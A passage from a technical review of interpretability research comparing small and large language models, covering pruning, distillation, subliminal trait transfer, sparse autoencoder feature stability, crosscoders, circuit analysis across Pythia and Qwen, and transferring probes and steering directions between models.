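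### Small models made from larger ones

Developers can make a small model from a larger one in two main ways, which they often combine. In structured pruning, the developer estimates how much the larger model's predictions depend on each of its parts, such as a layer, an attention head or an MLP unit. The developer then deletes the least important parts, along with the weights that connect them to the rest. If an MLP has 8,000 units and the developer keeps 5,000, the weights of those 5,000 are at first exact copies of the original ones. The pruned model usually predicts much worse than the original, so the developer trains it further to recover the lost accuracy.

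Distillation involves a smaller model, the student, and a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text, but the student tries to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives, usually by minimising

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the text reads "she poured the tea into a cup", and before the last word the teacher gives "cup" a probability of 0.6, "mug" 0.3 and "bowl" 0.1. Ordinary training on this sentence rewards only "cup", while distillation also teaches the student that "mug" is half as likely. The teacher learned this from its own training text, so distillation can pass on regularities from documents that the student never sees.

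A pruned model inherits weights from its parent, and with them some of the parent's directions and circuits. If a distilled model starts from random weights, it inherits only the teacher's pattern of predictions. It can reproduce that pattern with different circuits, because the training target includes no information about the teacher's internals.

Pruning may break circuits that a small model would otherwise inherit from its parent. If it removes the first head of an induction circuit, for example, the second no longer receives the information it needs, even though its own weights are intact. Further training may restore the copying behaviour by using another head, possibly in another layer, in place of the first. The small model would then copy as its parent does, but with a partly different circuit. A researcher who finds a circuit in a pruned model therefore has to check whether the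 parent has it too.

According to Vicidomini, Meta reports that it pruned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B from Llama 3.1 and then used distillation, and Google reports that it trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B on the predictions of a larger teacher. The two Llama models with an emotion correlation of 0.919 are therefore a pruned model and either its parent or a close relative of its parent. Jeong describes them as sharing an architectural lineage but having learned from different data mixtures at different times, and takes their similarity as evidence that a family keeps its identity across sizes. Pruning is a simpler explanation, because part of the smaller network began as a copy of part of its parent. It might also explain why the emotions were easiest to separate at nearly the same relative depth in both models (39 and 38 per cent of the way through).

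Meta pruned both Llama models in the informal CKA test from the same generation, and Vicidomini's family pairs include the same two models. Because these results all concern the products of one pruning effort, they are not independent evidence that small and large models converge when they learn from similar data. None shows how alike two Llama models would be if each had started from its own random weights.

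Vicidomini tested whether distillation explains the agreement between models in general, and preregistered the prediction that models without a teacher would agree less with the rest. The prediction failed. TinyLlama 1.1B and OLMo 2 1B, which their developers trained from scratch, ranked fifth and seventh of the 14 models in average agreement, above the base Gemma 2 model and both Llama 3.2 models. This is good evidence that truth directions can be arranged similarly in models that don't share a teacher. It does not show why models in the same family agree more than others, which would require comparing related and unrelated models within a family.

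Vicidomini considers the comparison of TinyLlama with Llama 3.2 1B the cleaner one, because the models have the same architecture and nearly the same size but different origins. In both models, a probe that could use the whole activation vector had a 0.831 probability of ranking a random true statement above a random false one. Vicidomini concludes that distillation left no measurable trace on this property. But equal scores show only that truth is equally easy to read from the two models, and their geometry could still be quite different. When the probe could use only a single direction, the scores were 0.748 for TinyLlama and 0.690 for Llama. The models may therefore differ in how they spread this information over directions, though a single pair cannot show whether distillation is the cause.

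Related models also vary in how similar they remain. In Vicidomini's study, the base and instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 3B had a corrected agreement of 0.983, while those of Gemma 2 2B had 0.882. Of the 14 models, the Gemma instruct model had the lowest agreement with the others. Wang and colleagues found that the training method affects how much a model's internal structure changes. They trained some copies of one Llama 3.1 8B model on example answers and others on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization). They then measured how far the internal directions connected with sycophancy and repetition had moved, on a scale where 1 means no movement. The average was 0.745 after training on examples and 0.939 after training on preferences.

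### Traits that pass through generated text

Models can also become related when one trains on text that another generated. A surprising case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, then has it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trains on those numbers, which do not mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and showed it in the open model Qwen 2.5 7B.

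Their explanation depended on a shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument begins with a teacher and a student that have the same parameters, after which the teacher's parameters change by a small amount δ. Let the table J list how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, minimising half the squared difference, its parameters change by

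s = ηJᵀJδ.

Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

δ · s = η‖Jδ‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves directly against the teacher's change, and it usually moves partly along it, even when the text has nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts from other parameters, its own table J′ replaces the first Jᵀ, and the product can have either sign. If it has a different number of parameters, the two changes cannot even be multiplied.

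Cloud and colleagues also failed to transfer traits between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts this. It varied the initial weights, data order, corpus, model size and architecture of base models, and found that transfer did not require the teacher and student to share any of these. The calculation above still gives a reason for traits to pass between models with the same initial weights, but traits must also be able to pass in some other way.

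The effect is therefore not a reliable sign of common ancestry, and a developer cannot rule it out by using a teacher from another family. Shared ancestry might still make transfer stronger or more frequent. The cause is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, the effect depends at least partly on the training method. In either case, the experiments measure a preference in the student's answers, and a student could acquire that preference without acquiring the teacher's internal structure.

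The source of generated text also affects more ordinary abilities. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write text from only the marker that opens a document, with no prompt. They trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B on about 5 million tokens from each of four sources and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The model improved most when trained on its own text and next most when trained on text from Qwen 2.5 7B. Text from Qwen3 8B helped less, although that model is more capable than Qwen 2.5 7B. Text from Llama 3.2 1B helped least and often made the trained model worse.

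When Alemohammad and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on text from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it did no better than when trained on its own text, and it did worse on two benchmarks, so the Qwen text was not better for every model. Familiarity did not explain the ranking either. The small Qwen model's own text and the Llama text were almost equally hard for it to predict, with average losses of 9.10 and 9.01, but only its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that text from a related model changes the student's parameters in more useful directions, though they did not measure those directions.

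They describe the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models as having the same lineage, in the loose sense that both belong to one generation with a common training recipe. The experiment does not establish that either model came from the other. The advantage of the 7B model's text over the Qwen3 model's text could therefore come from more similar training data or from some other part of the recipe. With one source model of each kind, peculiarities of the individual models are also hard to rule out. The study measured only benchmark scores, so it provides only indirect evidence about internal structure.

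### Corpus, architecture and ancestor

The available models share different combinations of the three possible causes, which makes some pairs much more useful than others.

| Pair of models | Same corpus | Same architecture | Shared ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| A base model and its instruct version | Yes, before fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 2.8B | Yes | Yes | No |
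| Two sizes from DataDecide, different corpora | No | Yes | No |
| TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 1B | No | Yes | No |

The Llama and base–instruct pairs produced many of the highest scores, but they cannot isolate the effect of training data because the models also share an ancestor. Pythia's models do not share an ancestor, and DataDecide also varies the corpus while keeping the architecture fixed. Running the four-model experiment within DataDecide would give a fair estimate of the effect of a shared corpus. If a shared corpus made little difference to the scores, it could not explain much of the resemblance within families. Comparing DataDecide's scores with Pythia's would be less reliable because the two suites differ in more than their data.

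Studies of released models suggest that family-specific causes have fairly weak effects on some kinds of structure. Agreement on the arrangement of truth directions was 0.786 between models from different families and 0.076 higher within a family. Belonging to the same family added even less to agreement on the contributions of units connected with sycophancy. Most of this agreement therefore does not require a common architecture, developer or ancestor.

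Transfer between families may still require common training data, because Sun and colleagues point out that the training sets of different families overlap significantly. Suppose two models from different families share 60 per cent of their text and two from the same family share 95 per cent. The family advantage would then reflect only the extra 35 percentage points of overlap, and the total effect of shared data could be much larger. The monolingual models that Zhou and colleagues studied are a better test because they had almost no text in common. They still arranged translated sentences in similar ways, but that result concerns general geometry, and nobody has shown that truth directions or sycophancy would persist under such a complete change of data.

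An experimenter could separate the effect of ancestry from the effect of the corpus by comparing three small models with one large model, all trained on corpus A with the same tokenizer. The first two small models would start from random weights. One would train on the text in the ordinary way, and the other would learn to match the large model's predictions on it. The third would start as a pruned copy of the large model and continue training. If the first two had a similarity score of 0.70 with the large model and the third scored 0.85, inherited weights would account for the extra similarity. If the first scored 0.70 and the other two scored 0.85, learning from the large model's predictions would be enough to produce the extra similarity. The experimenter would also need several seeds for each run and the same untrained controls as in any other comparison.

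A fourth small model, pruned in the same way but retrained on corpus B, would show how long inherited structure lasts when the data change. If it came to resemble a model trained only on corpus B, the later data would matter more than the inherited weights. If it stayed close to its parent, a researcher could have good reason to trust it as a stand-in for the parent, but because of the copied weights rather than a shared corpus.

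## Whether the same features and circuits appear at different sizes

Most scores comparing related models measure their geometry, which does not establish that the models share features or circuits. Researchers have therefore also tried to match individual features between small and large models, and to find the circuit for a single task at several sizes. The feature comparisons rely on a tool that gives different results when researchers train it twice on the same model. The circuit comparisons are more consistent, but the best one covers only one model family, which has a single training corpus and architecture.

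### How researchers extract and match features

Researchers commonly look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They run a language model over a large amount of text, often a billion tokens or more, and save its vectors at one layer. They then train a separate network to turn each vector h into a list of feature strengths z, and to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁),

ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

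The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and allows no negative ones. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector ĥ is the sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimizes the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and leaves the language model unchanged.

If the autoencoder could use all its features for every token, few of them would have a clear meaning. Older designs therefore penalize the total strength of the active features, while the more recent TopK design keeps only the k largest entries of z, for example 64 out of 16,384. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts where it is most active.

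The order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so researchers have to match the features of two autoencoders before comparing them. If both autoencoders were trained on the same model, their feature directions lie in the same space, and the cosine between two directions measures their similarity. Researchers can pair each feature with its nearest match or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

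Cosine similarity is undefined between directions from models of different widths, so researchers run both models on the same text and pair the features that are active on the same tokens. This requires both models to split the text into the same tokens, so most of these comparisons are made within a model family. Models in a family usually also share much of their training data, which makes the method poorly suited to separating the effect of the training data from the effect of the family.

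### Matched features in Pythia and Gemma

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of this kind in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired features by activity, then tested whether the directions of the paired features were related to one another in the same way in both models. Their main measure, SVCCA, discards the minor directions in each set, then averages the correlations between the best-matching directions that remain. They also used RSA, which compares the distances between features in one model with those in the other.

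Features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Their RSA score was only 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. Unlike RSA, SVCCA can correct for stretching, so the features seem to span similar spaces in the two models without being at similar distances from one another.

These scores describe only part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept a pair only if its two features shared a keyword among their five most activating tokens. They also removed cases where several features matched the same one. Usually about 20 per cent of the pairs remained, probably those whose features were most closely tied to particular words. The Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens of text, so a feature active once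 in 100,000 tokens would probably not appear in it.

Within that selection, the agreement extends to features within a single topic. In Pythia 70M and 160M, 24 matched features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs among the emotion features. For 228 features connected with time, the scores were 0.59 and 0.05. Features for countries scored 0.72 in the Pythia pair but 0.39 between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, which was not clearly above the shuffled score of 0.17.

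Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, repeated the comparison of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with much the same method. The best pair of layers had an SVCCA of 0.73, while random pairings averaged between 0.005 and 0.034. Pairs of middle layers mostly scored between 0.64 and 0.71, and early layers about 0.35. The highest RSA was 0.22. Son and colleagues suggest that researchers could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. That does not follow from these scores, because a direction from the 2B model has 2,304 numbers and cannot be added to the 9B model's 3,584-number vectors without some translation.

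The Pythia result is better evidence about size than the Gemma results, because the two Pythia models were trained on the same corpus but do not derive from a common model. Distillation could also have made the features of the two Gemma 2 models more alike. But because the Pythia models had the same corpus, tokenizer and basic design, we can't tell which of these their agreement depends on.

### Two autoencoders on one model

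A feature match between model sizes is hard to interpret without knowing how well two autoencoders agree on a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by the weights that detect features (W₁) and matching by the directions that rebuild the activations (W₂) both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

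Only about 30 per cent of the 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B were shared, compared with 42 per cent of about 33,000 for Pythia 160M. The lower figure for Llama is not necessarily an effect of model size, because overlap also fell when Paulo and Belrose gave Pythia's autoencoders larger dictionaries. Longer training raised the overlap. Even with nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

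Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that description could predict fairly well which texts would activate it. The second autoencoder had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

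Autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds can find different features, which weakens claims that two model sizes have different features. Suppose a small and a large model have the same features, but a second autoencoder trained on either model finds only 30 per cent of what the first one found. A comparison between the two sizes that matched 28 per cent of the features would then be close to the best possible result. Someone who didn't know about the 30 per cent ceiling would think that 72 per cent of the small model's features were missing from the large one.

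Variation between autoencoders also limits claims of universality. Even with strong agreement in a filtered fifth of the features, other features may have no match because the models differ or because the autoencoders do, and the comparison cannot distinguish these cases. Lan and colleagues compared autoencoders trained from two seeds on Pythia 70M, using relatively little text. The average SVCCA between corresponding layers was 0.376, well below the 0.70 between two sizes of Gemma. The two Gemma models are not more alike than Pythia 70M is to itself, so scores from autoencoders of different quality are not comparable.

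The type of autoencoder may matter as much as the model. Lan and colleagues compared a late layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct with the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found an SVCCA of just 0.3, although the models have the same size and design. The two models' autoencoders differed in type and dictionary size. Lan and colleagues also used the Gemma Scope autoencoders. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one random seed for the whole collection. A shared seed can make features look more consistent than they are, at least between layers of one model. This effect should be weaker between the 2B and 9B Gemma models, because their autoencoders start from weight matrices of different shapes.

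### Which features come back

More recently, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features depend on the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared about 75 per cent of the time. Roughly half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

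These figures are much higher than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because the model and dictionary were smaller. Gerasimov and colleagues also required only the directions in W₂ to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports agreement under both a loose criterion of this kind and a strict one, which makes results easier to compare across studies.

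Gerasimov and colleagues removed features of each kind from the rebuilt vectors, taking four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned spelling, and 39 per cent of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles.

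Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. As a simplified example, suppose one autoencoder describes a four-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another uses (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets cover the same region, but the cosine between any direction in one set and any direction in the other is ½ or −½. A researcher using a threshold of 0.7 would therefore find no shared features.

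Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but each direction they found in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, but it may not explain all of them in a real model. The result suggests that comparisons between models of different sizes should match small groups of related features as well as single ones.

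A researcher can also train several autoencoders on each model before concluding that a feature is missing. If a feature has a 30 per cent chance of appearing in any one run, the chance that it appears in none of ten runs is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If it has a 5 per cent chance, that figure rises to about 60 per cent. Repetition helps with moderately unstable features but not much with the least stable ones. More training text did not remove the least stable features either, and their share levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens.

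The choice of text used to train the autoencoder could also produce differences that are mistaken for effects of the language model's own corpus. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work by Cho and colleagues, who found that features were more consistent across seeds when the autoencoder was trained on text the language model had generated. If two models were trained on different corpora, the same autoencoder text could therefore suit one better than the other. A comparison of such models would be worth repeating with autoencoder text close to each model's corpus.

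The autoencoder's settings also have a large effect on how many features are stable. In the GPT-2 layer, 81 per cent of features were stable with an older design that uses a penalty, against 52 per cent with TopK, but the older design reconstructed the activations less accurately. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M from three seeds and varied k, the number of active features. The share of features that appeared in every run was 64 per cent when k was 64, 56 per cent when it was 128, and 3 per cent when it was 256. When k was 256, most features were rarely or never active, but even among the active ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

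Lim and colleagues then tried to predict stability from a single autoencoder, using six statistics such as how often a feature is active. The best predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to reappear in another run, which surprised the researchers because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose between directions. Most matches seem genuine, rather than a result of crowding making it easy to find some similar direction in another run. Matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had almost no correlation.

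A predictor of which features are stable, fitted on Pythia 70M, also worked on larger Pythia models. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one. At equal amounts of autoencoder training, it scored 0.839 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, compared with 0.842 and 0.831 for predictors fitted on those models directly. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor fitted on GPT-2. The predictor carries over a rule about which features are stable, not the features themselves. The larger drop on GPT-2 would be expected if shared training data mattered, but GPT-2 also differs from Pythia in design and tokenizer.

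Stable features result from the language model's training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Lan and colleagues found that features from trained and untrained versions of Pythia 70M had little in common. A readable description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, and a match across seeds is better evidence.

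### Features found in only one model

A crosscoder avoids separate dictionaries by describing two models at once. It encodes both models' activations for the same text into one list of feature strengths, and then rebuilds each model's vector with its own set of directions. If feature i has the direction aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B, the ratio

‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

is near 1 when the feature matters only for A, near 0 when it matters only for B, and about ½ when it matters equally for both. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both vectors reduces the error twice.

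Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the crosscoder design so that some features can help reconstruct only one model's activations. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B and found a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, and weakening it made the answers more truthful. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Each feature's direction had almost no effect when they translated it into the other model with a fitted linear map.

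Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where these features come from. The Qwen feature might come from the original training corpus, from later fine-tuning on approved answers, or from both. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B, so the similarity may reflect common ancestry. A third feature, which makes OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refuse requests that might involve copyrighted text, seems more likely to come from training in how to respond than from the original corpus.

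A feature exclusive to one model also does not mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can encode what the Chinese Communist Party's positions are without having a single direction that makes its output reflect them. The number of exclusive features does not measure how different two models are, because the experimenter sets their share in advance, at 5 per cent in the main experiments. Most exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Here too, the features found varied with the seed. The broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three.

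Architecture can also affect which features seem exclusive to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The comparison, made with a crosscoder, showed significantly fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model. The result can isolate the effect of architecture only if both models were trained on the same text.

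The DataDecide models would allow a direct test of how training data affects features. A researcher could train a crosscoder on two models of the same size, one trained on Dolma and the other on the version without code, and look for features that only the first model has, most obviously features for programming. If these features appeared with several crosscoder seeds, and again at a second model size, that would be much stronger evidence that they depend on the training data than any comparison of Llama and Qwen can provide.

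### The same circuit in larger Pythia models

Circuits are easier to compare across sizes because researchers can define them by a task and test what happens when they disable parts of the model. The standard example comes from Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who found in 2022 that induction heads appeared after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of every size they studied.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extended this to other circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and completing a sentence about a war that began in 1732 with a later year. For each model, at many points in training, they estimated how much each connection between components mattered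 for the task. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced the activity everywhere else with activity from a misleading prompt.

In the task with two names, the circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and others use this information to direct attention away from "John". Then "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues worked out these steps in Pythia 160M and then checked how much each one mattered in larger models. The main steps were important at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters; the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. However, Pythia 160M detected the repetition with induction heads alone, while the larger models also used heads that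 respond specifically to duplicate tokens.

Most of the relevant heads also appeared at similar points in training. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. This agrees with Trott's finding for heads that attend to the preceding token. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are useful most often, so models trained on the same text learn them at about the same point. If so, a different corpus could change the timing, as repetitive text did for induction heads in experiments by Chen and colleagues.

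The algorithm was more stable than the components that carried it out. In Pythia 160M, one attention head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. As another head stopped predicting the next item in sequences such as the days of the week, a head in a later layer began to do so more strongly. A researcher who tracked only one head could therefore wrongly report that a circuit had disappeared when it had moved to other heads.

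Circuits in larger models also had more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. A circuit diagram drawn from a small model will therefore probably be incomplete for a larger one. Circuits may not take up a larger share of larger models, though, since those models also have more heads.

Tigges and colleagues' study of the Pythia models is the best evidence so far that a circuit can carry over between sizes. The models were trained on the same data, and none was derived from another. But the study covered only simple tasks that small models can learn, and in the larger models it mainly checked for steps already known from the small one. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. The models also share a basic architecture, so the study doesn't show that the shared training data is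 the reason circuits can carry over.

### Attention design as a rival explanation

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that a model's attention design predicts the layout of its circuits better than its size does. In ordinary multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which earlier positions the head attends to, and the values are the information it collects from them. To save memory, grouped-query attention gives each head its own queries but has several heads share one set of keys and values.

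Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen 2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were the two-name problem, copying from repeated random tokens, and recalling facts that all models in the family knew. For each task, Venkatesh disabled attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80 per cent of the possible damage.

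| Model | Attention | Two names | Copying | Facts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 160M | Multi-head | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Multi-head | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Multi-head | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query models concentrate their circuits in one or two heads, while multi-head models spread them over tens to hundreds. The table clearly shows the general contrast, but some results fall outside those ranges. Two of the Qwen models needed six heads for copying, and the Pythia models needed only two to five for the two-name task. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the paper also reports in one place that breaking factual recall took eight heads, not one.

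Part of the contrast may come from the counting method. Disabling one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 query heads and four shared sets in each layer, so one intervention can affect seven heads, while in Pythia it affects one. A fairer test would disable one query head at a time in both families, or compare each shared set in Qwen with a group of seven heads in Pythia.

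Some of the apparent bottlenecks may not be circuits for the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first attention layer. Disabling it could corrupt the input to all later layers and damage almost any ability. Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers as a control and found no similar harm, but this doesn't rule out general damage from disabling a head in the first layer. Measuring how well the models predict unrelated text after the same intervention would help show whether the damage is general.

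Pythia and Qwen also differ in corpus, tokenizer and training procedure, which is the most important limitation for questions of provenance. Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. Until someone trains such models, data instead of scale could explain the results nearly as well as architecture instead of scale. The results do show that size is not the only factor, since Qwen 2.5 7B needed fewer heads for copying than Pythia 1.4B.

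Size also made a difference within the families. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the most important head for the two-name task was in the last fifth of the model, but in the larger Qwen models it was in the first layer. Pythia 160M had a head that attended to the right positions for copying, but the model did not predict the repeated tokens better than chance. Tigges and colleagues had found working induction heads in the same model on ordinary sentences. Whether a circuit seems present may therefore depend on whether the test measures attention patterns or predictions, and on whether it uses natural text or random tokens.

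If its models are labelled correctly, *Convergence Without Understanding* offers independent evidence that attention design matters. Disabling a single head changed up to 63 per cent of answers in the models labelled multi-head, compared with up to 20 per cent in those labelled grouped-query. However, the multi-head group includes Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B, and Venkatesh describes the whole Qwen 2.5 family as using grouped-query attention. If that is right, the 63 per cent figure belongs to a grouped-query model, and the contrast between the two designs disappears. Even with the original labels, the result would point the opposite way from Venkatesh's, because single heads would matter less in grouped-query models.

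### Information that models share but may not use

*Convergence Without Understanding* also found the drop in CKA mentioned earlier, from 0.875 before the decision layers to 0.274 after them. The boundary was the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models, so it does not come from a few unusual pairs.

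The high score before the boundary may have little to do with training. The average CKA between untrained versions of the same models was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models in the same test. These averages may cover different layers from the 0.875, but they suggest that transformers with different designs can score highly before training. The low score after the boundary could come from differences in training data, tokenizers or both, since later layers prepare a prediction in each model's own vocabulary.

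Similarity was also a poor sign of a shared solution. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The paper suggests that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so models that succeed must work alike. This explanation came after the result, but researchers could test it on other subjects with few valid methods, such as formal logic.

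Two models can represent the same information without either using it to produce its answers. For example, both might represent the length of a question. If longer questions are harder, a classifier could use that representation to predict whether a model will answer correctly. But if the model doesn't use length to produce its answer, removing the length information would make the classifier worse and leave the answer unchanged.

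To test for this, the study trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed the models' answers in 1.5 per cent of cases on the few problems every model had solved, and in 5.5 per cent on a larger set that at least ten models had solved.

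This is good evidence that these directions have little influence on the answers, though a model might compensate for their loss in other ways. It does not show that shared features are generally unused. To find out whether a small and a large model use a feature in the same way, researchers have to change it in both and compare the effects, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with the political features of Llama and Qwen.

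## Whether a tool built in one model works in another

Researchers can test whether two models use a feature the same way by building a tool for it in one model and trying it in the other. Recent experiments have had considerable success, but their results depend heavily on the text researchers use to translate between the models. This text is easily confused with the models' training text.

### Carrying a tool and measuring the result

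The researcher runs both models on the same prompts and saves one vector per prompt from a chosen layer of each. The source model is where the tool comes from, and the target model is where it will be used. Ridge regression then gives a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_T ≈ M h_S + b,

where h_S is the source's vector for a prompt and h_T is the target's. The prompts need no labels.

A steering direction δ is a difference between two states, so the map's offset cancels and the direction becomes Mδ in the target. A probe w turns a state into a score, so it needs a different rule. The researcher fits a second map N from the target back to the source and computes w · (N h_T), which is equivalent to using Nᵀw as a probe in the target. For example, if the target's numbers are all twice as large as the source's, a steering step of 1 in the source becomes 2 in the target, but a probe weight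 of 1 must become ½ to give the same score.

To judge the carried tool, the researcher compares it with the tool that the target's own labelled data would produce. Recovery is the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool achieves:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀).

E₀ is the result with no tool. If a model refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests without steering, 52 per cent when steered with its own refusal direction, and 27 per cent when steered with a carried one, recovery is (27 − 2)/(52 − 2), or 50 per cent. Recovery exceeds 100 per cent if the carried tool works better than the native one, and is negative if it does worse than no tool.

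The ratio means little when the native tool has little effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal on 20 ordered pairs of models. The success rate was 71.0 per cent with carried directions, 68.0 per cent with native ones and 65.7 per cent for a baseline. If the baseline stands for no tool, the carried directions gained 5.3 points and the native ones 2.3, a recovery of 230 per cent, although the advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant.

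Random controls are also necessary, because a strong enough push in any direction can change a model's behaviour. One control is a random direction in the target model. Another is a random direction in the source model, transferred with the same map, which shows whether the map itself produces the effect.

### Transfer within a family

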